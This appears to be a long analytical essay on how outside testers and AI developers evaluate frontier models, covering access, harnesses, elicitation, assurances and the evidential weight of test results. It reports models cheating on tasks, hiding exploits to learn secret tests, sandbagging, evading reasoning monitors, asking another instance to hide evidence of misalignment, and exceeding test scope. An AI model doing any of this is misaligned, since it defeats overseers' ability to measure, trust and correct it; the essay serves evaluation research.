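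Apollo wants outside testers to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a company can make its own model less aware of being tested, outside testers should be able to do so too. More generally, Apollo asks that outside testers get the same types of access as internal teams, unless the company can show that a tester doesn't need them. The EU's Code of Practice already lists activations and gradients as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators, where appropriate.

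The strongest evidence for Apollo's position is that the developers use these methods themselves. It is less certain that outsiders could use them well in a short test. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the blue team trained probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Access to activations is of limited use to a tester who has no time to check what a detector is reacting to.

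Developers have security and commercial reasons to limit this access. The weights are easier to steal when more people and systems have access to them. Activations and log-probabilities can both reveal a model's design, even if the weights stay on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning through an API reveals less about the design, but it can create a dangerous version of the model. Che and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples bypassed GPT-3.5's safeguards.

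In the gpt-oss case, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published only a general description of their training, partly to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI also had METR remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper, because the company considers such drafts confidential.

Apollo replies that sensitive tests could be run in protected, isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to further research. Such environments would protect against theft better than against the loss of trade secrets, since testers would still learn about the model's design. The objections are weakest when the developer runs a training job specified by the tester and returns only the test results. The tester then never handles the weights or activations, but has to trust that the developer ran the job properly.

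### Whether fine-tuning matters for closed models

Most users of a closed model can't change its weights, so a developer might argue that results after fine-tuning are irrelevant to its release. This is partly right, because a user who can only write prompts may never reach the score that a tester gets through training. With Representation Rerouting, for example, the best prompt attack reached 28% and tampering reached 66%, so a decision based on the higher figure would be very cautious.

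A thief could fine-tune stolen weights as freely as anyone can fine-tune an open model. This wouldn't always take a large budget, since a few dozen examples were often enough to recover suppressed knowledge in Che and colleagues' tests.

The developer may also train the model further after release. If a small amount of training can draw out a dangerous skill, an update meant to improve something else could do so by accident. A test before release would at least let the developer know to check for this.

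A model that sandbags, or hides a skill during a test, could still use that skill after release, even if nobody changes the model again. Fine-tuning helps the tester measure what such a model can already do, whether or not users can fine-tune it themselves.

The developer's argument is stronger when the training is long and specialised. A model that learns to hack only after millions of dollars of extra training poses little immediate risk to the public if its weights are secure, whereas one that needs a single demonstration is much more worrying. Testers who fine-tune a closed model should therefore report its scores before and after training, and how much data and computing power they used.

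## Agent software, reasoning traces and the developer's know-how

Testers who can't train a model can still change the software around it, but they often have to rediscover what the developer already knows. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to write private reasoning before each reply or action, and its products keep that reasoning in the conversation while the model works. When the conversation gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The model still runs in a scaffold without these features, but it may perform much worse, and the tester may not notice.

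Internal teams also learn from tests that went wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces a surprisingly low score to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning, and mentions that this had happened before on a public benchmark.

A developer can also test a new model on real conversations that users had with earlier models, which an outside tester does not have. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.6 Sol respond instead. On coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, the new model did something in about 1 case in 400 that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

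Developers can pass on some of this knowledge easily. OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding agent. In July 2026 OpenAI also publicly advised all users of its models to use the newer of its two APIs, retain the reasoning and turn on compaction. Following this advice takes a tester far less time and money than fine-tuning the model.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

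ARC-AGI-3 shows how much such settings can matter. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI's staff studied its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. On the public games, retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

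OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested. But ARC Prize found a large difference as well when it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on 3 September 2026. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter. These are the best results with each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons:

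| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster. A tester with an unsuitable harness can therefore get a lower score and run out of tokens sooner.

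Comparisons between models can be misleading for the same reason. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

We can't infer from these results how much an outside tester usually loses. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness minimal to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do would choose a harness that suits it, and OpenAI had already published the relevant settings. The games also depend unusually heavily on memory, which matters little in a test of separate questions. Even with the same model and games, the difference ranged from 36 to 81 points, so testers can't correct their own scores by adding a fixed number.

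Outsiders may also be able to build a good harness. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with a published score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

The developer's scaffold isn't always the best one for a test. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold on roughly comparable tasks. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different workflows.

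This result weakens a common criticism of METR. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's harness is "almost certainly worse" than Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that METR therefore misses much recent progress. But for at least one model, METR's harness seems to have done better on METR's tasks. The criticism could still hold for everyday programming, which may suit the companies' products better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists further research on how scaffolds affect time horizons.

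### What the reasoning can show

Improving the scaffold can raise a score, but it doesn't help testers explain the remaining failures. They can read the raw chain of thought to investigate those. They need separate permission to read it, because a harness can preserve reasoning without showing it to the tester, as ARC Prize's Provider Adapter did with Astra.

The reasoning can help a tester distinguish between four explanations for a result:

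| Explanation | What the reasoning might contain | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Serious attempts that end in errors | A model that is holding back could write a convincing failed attempt |
| Refusal | A decision to avoid a harmful request, perhaps with a vague answer | The model may refuse without explaining why |
| Sandbagging | A plan to do badly, perhaps after recognising the test | The model may not write the plan down |
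| Cheating | A search for the scoring code or the expected answer | The model may treat an exploit as a legitimate solution |

Written reasoning seems most useful for detecting complicated behaviour. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a study in which AI systems could use clues to answer questions that were otherwise too hard. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect the clue's use from that reasoning. By the same logic, a model may have to plan in writing to secretly sabotage a long research task, but it needs much less reasoning to choose a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test.

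METR's check of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for sandbagging was quite limited. METR examined 81 transcripts, but only 31 came from a capability test. The other 50 came from scenarios about harmful behaviour or evading oversight. METR ran an automated monitor on 51 transcripts and read the remaining 30 by hand. The monitor flagged seven runs, which METR's staff concluded were all false alarms.

In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. It would miss about one in five even if real sandbagging looked like those examples. Some of the reasoning was also hard to interpret, such as a concern in one run that a programming solution might be invalid because of "code illusions". METR drew no confident conclusions from this small sample.

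METR could read the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only by using a version without zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't store a tester's queries. OpenAI might therefore keep a record of METR's tasks. A developer with such records could train later models on those tasks, even by accident, which would make the test less useful.

Training can also make reasoning traces less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. METR therefore welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. But a tester can't tell from the transcripts alone whether a developer has followed that practice.

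In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say that it was being tested, according to Transformer. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. OpenAI warned of the second possibility in its system card, and METR observed substantial awareness of the evaluation environment in its own tests of the model.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

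When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the raw chain of thought, the two versions of the model, the Codex guide and OpenAI's answers to its questionnaire. METR still did not get a usable time horizon from the evaluation.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests used to score its work.

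From the same runs, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The estimates can differ this much because METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and defines the time horizon as the length at which the curve falls to 50%. Results on the longest tasks have a large effect on that length. If a model seems to solve most of them, the curve may not reach 50% until far beyond any task in the suite. METR considers a figure of 270 hours well outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

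Cheating creates much the same problem as refusals, because the tester doesn't know how the model would have done on those tasks without it. The raw chain of thought can help a tester detect cheating, but it can't show whether the model would have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't worked. To learn that, METR would have had to fix the bugs or change the instructions and run the tasks again. METR believes that both the scaffold's prompts and the task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. A developer that has used the model for months probably has a better idea of which instructions work.

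METR had no robust measurement of its own, so it relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. On that basis, METR judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

This conclusion may well be right, but it is only partly independent of OpenAI. METR doesn't specify in its post which benchmark scores OpenAI shared, so readers can't judge how strongly they support the conclusion. If cheating had inflated those scores, the model would be weaker than it seemed, and METR's conclusion would be even more likely to be right. But if OpenAI's tests had underestimated the model's abilities, METR's time-horizon results could hardly have revealed the error, because they were compatible with anything from a modest improvement to an enormous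 one.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of the model misbehaving inside the company, including attempts to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR argued that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

The argument depends on the model misbehaving openly. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be better aligned or just better at avoiding detection. METR said it couldn't tell which in a traditional pre-deployment test, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

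### What a developer's assurances add

Testers can also ask the developer about things they can't observe. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI to answer in its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR also used an AI monitor to review the model's reasoning, which detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR said OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the capability measurements and monitoring results weren't misleading.

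The public can't assess those answers in detail. Sato, a member of METR's staff, explained in a comment that METR had left the specific wording of the checklist and some further details out of its public report. METR was more open about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, when it published a summary of OpenAI's assurances. The table gives some of them, together with the evidence that a tester would need to check each one:

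| OpenAI's assurance | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Training records, or fine-tuning by the tester |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The training data and the rules for rewarding answers |
| The capabilities METR measured fitted the increase in effective training compute | Compute figures and results for earlier models |
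| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | Internal test results, including unpublished ones |
| It had shared any techniques or tools known to drastically improve performance | Internal scaffolds and their scores |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Records of how staff used the model |

METR said it had assumed these assurances were true without verifying them. With access only to the model and its reasoning, it couldn't have checked most of them. A transcript doesn't show what OpenAI rewarded during training or whether another team has a better scaffold.

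The assurances are still useful. They make the developer consider specific ways a test could be misleading, and its staff may discover a problem while preparing the answers. They also give the tester a clear statement to compare with later evidence, so if a former employee or a court case revealed that OpenAI had held back an important tool, METR could point to the answer that was wrong. That possibility gives the company a reason to be careful, especially if the exact wording is public.

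Even if these statements are true, they could leave a large gap. OpenAI promised to share techniques that "drastically" improve performance, but it could keep that promise while withholding several techniques whose smaller gains add up. The assurance about "direct" pressure on the model's reasoning doesn't rule out indirect pressure. For example, rewarding answers that look honest might also change how the model reasons.

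A developer can also be honestly mistaken. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 until its staff examined the attempts. If a tester had asked earlier whether OpenAI knew how to greatly improve that score, the company could truthfully have said no. A developer can only give assurances based on what it knows, so they are most useful when its staff have already tried hard to improve the results.

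Some evaluations have no such assurances. METR lists no company involvement in its tests of models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of the Qwen models). It had to rely on its own tests and on public information.

### METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had API access for 10 business days, half the minimum for AL1, and tested the model on five tasks. METR (2026) describes one as a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition in AI research and development. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a collection of rated arguments.

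METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not assess the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found the model to be a moderate improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 rather than a sudden jump. On long tasks, METR also found weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Unlike the time-horizon results for GPT-5.6 Sol, these findings gave METR some direct evidence of the model's limits. But better elicitation might have removed some of the weaknesses, and five tasks cover only a small part of AI research.

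Anthropic reported in its system card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with its overall assessment of the model's research abilities. That is weaker than confirming the assessment, because METR's five tasks could show that the model had trouble with some research work but could not measure how quickly Anthropic's own staff were working.

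For that, METR needed evidence from inside the company. A few weeks later, after an investigation with much deeper access, METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was already moving about twice as fast, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even with this better evidence, the models themselves were no easier to measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

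## What an external result can confirm or refute

METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fitted Anthropic's overall view of the model but examined only part of it. An outside test can bear on four different claims. If the test has less time, compute or access than the developer's own, it can settle some of them much better than others:

| Claim | What a weaker outside test can establish |
|---|---|
| The model can do X | One valid success confirms it |
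| The model cannot do X | One valid success refutes it; a failure supports it only as far as the test would have revealed the ability |
| The developer's score is accurate | The tester can confirm or refute it by repeating the developer's set-up |
| The developer's method was adequate | A clearly better result refutes it; confirming it takes detailed knowledge of how the developer tested |

The claim being tested has to be specific. A test can settle whether a model can take over a particular simulated network within ten attempts, but not whether the model is dangerous in general.

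### Confirming that a model can do something

A genuine success shows that a model has the skill, at least under the test conditions, and testing with more resources would not change that. If a model breaks into a test network during a three-day evaluation, the tester's main job is to check that the success was genuine.

METR's first results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

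A genuine success may also prove less than it seems to. UK AISI tested how well GPT-6 Astra solves competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning. It estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model avoid detection by a monitor that reads its reasoning.

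UK AISI had limited time and couldn't complete its tests on agentic tasks. It confirmed that Astra has two abilities it might need to evade monitors, but in the summary OpenAI published, it made no claim about whether Astra does evade them.

### Flaws that the developer had missed

External testers can find a flaw in a developer's safeguards without matching its resources. In July 2025, CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI says that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate its user on other websites.

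CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers, and it would have reported the wrong conclusion if it had stopped there. It then built an attack, and a single success was enough to show that a skilled attacker could get past the protections.

UK AISI's work on biological safeguards in the same year produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described ways to get malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. In response, OpenAI changed its software, policy enforcement and classifier training. The outside work was useful even though these safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing.

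External testers can also be the first to notice something a model does. OpenAI learned from UK AISI on 3 August 2026 that its models had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test that began on 25 July.

OpenAI chose to publicise its work with CAISI and UK AISI, so these cases may not be typical. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues) reviewed 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no public company response that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding.

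Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, which would make their record better than the figure suggests. But a tester who refutes a safety claim often can't show that the company did anything about it.

### What a failed test is worth

When a model fails a test, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the capability depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it.

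Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model can do X. If it can, a weaker test detects the capability 40% of the time and a stronger test 90% of the time. If it can't, either test gives a false positive 5% of the time, perhaps because the model cheated.

With prior probability *p*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the probability that the model can do X is:

- after a negative result: *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]
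- after a positive result: *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

| | Weaker test (detects 40%) | Stronger test (detects 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a negative result | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| After a positive result | 67% | 82% |

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 could do X. The weaker test would miss 120 of them and correctly clear 760 of the other 800. So 120 of the 880 models it clears, or 13.6%, could do X. The stronger test would miss only 20, which is 2.6% of the 780 models it clears.

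The two tests differ much less after a positive result, and careful checking can remove most of the remaining difference. If the weaker tester reads the transcripts and cuts the false-positive rate to 0.5%, a positive result raises the probability to 95%. The same checking hardly improves a negative result. The probability is still 13.1%, and only better elicitation would lower it much.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. If a model already seems close to a dangerous level and the prior probability that it has reached that level is 50%, a negative result from the weaker test lowers the probability to 39%.

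These calculations are relevant to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which objects that evaluation organisations reverse the burden of proof by letting companies continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. The essay quotes UK AISI's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments" of a system's safety.

The objection is strong against a rule that allows a release whenever an outside test finds nothing. In the example, such a rule would allow the release of models with a 13.6% chance of having the capability, not much less than the 20% chance before the test. The objection is weaker against the tests themselves, since they can still reveal dangerous capabilities. A regulator could also require evidence that a test would probably have detected the capability before giving weight to a negative result.

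### Adding an outside test to the developer's test

An outside test usually supplements the developer's. Suppose the developer runs the stronger test and gets a negative result, which lowers the probability to 2.6%. If an outsider then runs the weaker test and also gets a negative result, the probability falls to 1.6%, assuming the two tests' errors are independent.

But the weaker test may find only what the stronger one would have found. If it also gives false positives only where the stronger test does, the stronger test's negative result guaranteed that the weaker one would be negative too. The weaker test's result then adds no evidence about the capability, and the probability stays at 2.6%.

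Even so, the outside test provides a check on the developer's report. If the developer's test revealed the capability but the developer hid or misread the result, the outside test in this example would also reveal it 44% of the time (40/90). A developer that hid a dangerous result would therefore face a considerable risk of exposure.

Real pairs of tests probably fall in between. If the weaker test detects 10% of the capabilities that the stronger one misses, and its false positives are independent, its negative result lowers the probability from 2.6% to 2.4%.

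Disagreement between tests can be more informative than agreement. If a weaker independent test gives a positive result after the stronger test found nothing, the probability that the model has the capability rises from 2.6% to about 17%. The developer and the external tester should then examine the success closely, because a genuine one would show that the model has the capability.

Several things can make the two sides miss the same capability or make the same mistake:

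- **The same checkpoint.** If a bug affects it, both sides may get results that are too low. Both may also miss a skill that appears only in the released version.
- **The same scaffold.** Both sides may miss a skill that requires a tool or a way of managing memory that the scaffold lacks.
- **Shared benchmarks.** OpenAI's virology test uses 322 questions from SecureBio. If SecureBio uses the same questions to test an OpenAI model, a wrong answer key or leaked questions would distort both scores.
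- **Supplied scores.** An outsider who relies on the developer's results, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, also takes over any errors in them.
- **A shared supplier.** Irregular said that its customers' separate incident disclosures in summer 2026 all came from one faulty evaluation scenario, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports.
- **The model's own behaviour.** A model that recognises both tests may hold back in both.

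OpenAI now gives outside testers guidance on maximum elicitation and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. Sharing methods in this way should help testers who would otherwise use a poor scaffold, but it unavoidably makes their errors more similar to OpenAI's. A tester with enough time can reduce this problem by running Codex first and then a scaffold of its own.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* similarly suggests that an outside auditor use both the company's tools and a standard set-up, and report both scores. It acknowledges that even checking whether the tested checkpoint matches the released model is difficult.

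### When elicitation sets an upper limit

To show that a model can't do something, a tester needs an upper limit on its performance, but a test score by itself gives only a lower limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains what else a developer would have to show.

Redwood defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a similar or easier task, tries to get the best possible performance on it, and uses the result to estimate an upper bound on the real risk.

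Redwood distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that people could get out of the model through prompts, scaffolds or training. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates what the model itself might do if real use brings out behaviour that the test did not.

Human-bounding elicitation works if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try an attack. A small outside team with one week doesn't meet this condition if the likely attacker is a state-backed group with months to work.

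The limit also applies only to the conditions that the testers considered. Attackers will use better scaffolds and training methods as these become available. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests and restrict access if the results get worse. It can't restrict access once the weights are public, and Redwood doubts that any team could do the work of all the researchers who might improve such a model.

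Generalization-bounding elicitation is harder because the model may underperform for reasons of its own. In one of the two methods Redwood considers, the developer only prompts a helpful-only model. The developer then has to list the ways the model might underperform, show that training has removed most of them, and argue that the others are unlikely. Training could remove a general reluctance to do harm, since it would probably appear in many training tasks, but a model that sandbags might hold back only on a few important tests.

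If the developer can't rule this out, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Redwood's argument for this method has three conditions:

1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
2. Training gives it a worse score for holding back.
3. Training then removes the behaviour.

Each of these can fail. Suppose a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing. If the only task on collusion between models is in the test set, a model that holds back only on collusion will never hold back during training.

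The second condition fails if people can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best work. AI agents on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, check their scores about eight times as often as human participants do. Training a model to imitate people could therefore teach it a less effective strategy. The third condition may fail if the developer has too few examples.

Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect if the developer leaves a safety margin. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends one in case the developer gets less out of a model than it should. For example, if a score of 60% would be dangerous and the test might miss up to 10 points, the developer should act at 50%. An outside test that might miss up to 30 points needs a 30-point margin, so a score of 35% on it wouldn't rule out the danger.

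### Whether models can hide their abilities

Redwood's author didn't think models at the time were capable of targeted sandbagging. If that were still true, prompting a helpful-only model would usually be enough. But recent evidence has weakened this part of the argument.

OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

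OpenAI had told Astra to underperform, so the experiment shows that it could do so, but not that it would choose to without being told. Apollo Research tested intention in the earlier GPT-5.5 by giving it a reason to do badly: high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but it may have done so because it suspected a test. According to OpenAI, its reasoning in 52% of samples showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs.

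A developer can therefore no longer argue that sandbagging is too difficult for its models. The developer needs evidence that its models aren't sandbagging, or that its elicitation would work even if they were.

Stress tests like those on password-locked models can provide some of that evidence, and they come close to measuring the detection rate in the probability example. But Redwood Research points out that a model that sandbags on its own may do so differently from one trained to sandbag. Researchers also can't use this method for skills that nobody knows how to elicit.

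A negative result can also become outdated. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release.

OpenAI's handling of biological risks shows how hard it is to infer an upper limit on a model's capabilities from its scores. The company describes its own tests of Astra and those of its partners as a "lower bound" on the model's capabilities. It also concluded Astra didn't need to be treated as Critical in biology, because none of its scores on four evaluations exceeded the threshold. That conclusion may be right, but to support it OpenAI would also need a reason to believe that better elicitation wouldn't push the scores over the threshold.

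### Checking the developer's score

Outsiders can check a developer's reported score by repeating the test under the same conditions, without finding the model's upper limit. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It compared its results with published scores for eight models from eight developers, released between 2023 and 2025.

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch's was statistically significant. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. For Mistral Large, Epoch used a score from another evaluator that the company had endorsed.

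This is good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA. It can't rule out small ones, because only differences of at least about 4 to 6 points would have been significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, though that could easily be chance.

GPQA is also unusually easy to repeat because the model only has to answer questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that choices at every stage of a test can change the score. Agentic tests involve many more such choices. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders could validate scores more accurately if they had the developer's sampling controls and knew whether it had tested a fine-tuned variant.

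Published reports often don't contain enough detail for this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each included useful details that the others left out.

Developers also have different incentives on different tests. A company wants a high score on GPQA because it makes the model look good. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score may let the company release the model with fewer safeguards. We can therefore infer little from Epoch's results about whether developers report dangerous capabilities accurately.

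Developers can also publish wrong scores by honest mistake. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra 19 days earlier, because it had set up the test incorrectly. An outsider who repeated the test with the correct setup could have exposed such an error, even with no better elicitation than OpenAI's.

Sometimes the developer and the external tester are both right but have tested different things. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

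AISI's result refutes only the broader idea that Astra stays in scope better than its predecessors in every setting. OpenAI had already warned in its system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable across settings.

### Whether developers use their advantage

A score can be accurate even if the method behind it was poor. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, based on one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. The first score was a poor estimate of what the model could do for a user who can retry.

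This example comes from AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review of the reports on o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some earlier models. It argues that developers often don't use their advantage in elicitation, and gives two other examples:

| Test | Developer's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
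| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% | 100% (other researchers) |

METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was more than twice Anthropic's, although Anthropic built the model. Anthropic scored the newer Sonnet 3.7 at only 0.24, so the choice of tester made ten times as much difference as the choice of model.

Anthropic replied in its own report that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. AI Lab Watch assumes this is because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but concedes there might be a good reason for the difference. If the two teams used different time limits or scoring, we can't attribute the whole difference to elicitation. Outsiders can't tell unless Anthropic publishes those details.

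An outsider can refute a developer's method without refuting the developer's conclusion about risk. In Meta's case, better elicitation raised the score from 5% to 100%, which showed that Meta's method was inadequate. But AI Lab Watch says the model didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its tests couldn't support it.

AI Lab Watch also criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, because a developer can probably get a model that succeeds 10% of the time to succeed much more often. AI Lab Watch finds that reasoning convincing.

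AI Lab Watch says its examples are "cherry-picked" because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that developers sometimes under-elicit their models, but not how often. They also don't show that outsiders are usually better at elicitation. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI's settings produced far higher scores than the official harness.

Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. One found Anthropic's high thresholds reasonably defensible because current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, and so overstate how useful models are in practice. On this view, under-elicitation matters less. Another claimed to have found previously unknown software vulnerabilities with Claude Sonnet 4 and took this as proof that the cyber results were too low, but gave no details that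 others could check.

The argument about memory has a weakness. If tests overstate practical usefulness in some ways and understate it in others, nobody knows whether the errors cancel out. Improving the elicitation and then adding harder tasks would be safer.

Developers have since become more explicit about the problem. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and says evaluators should describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested. In its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold.

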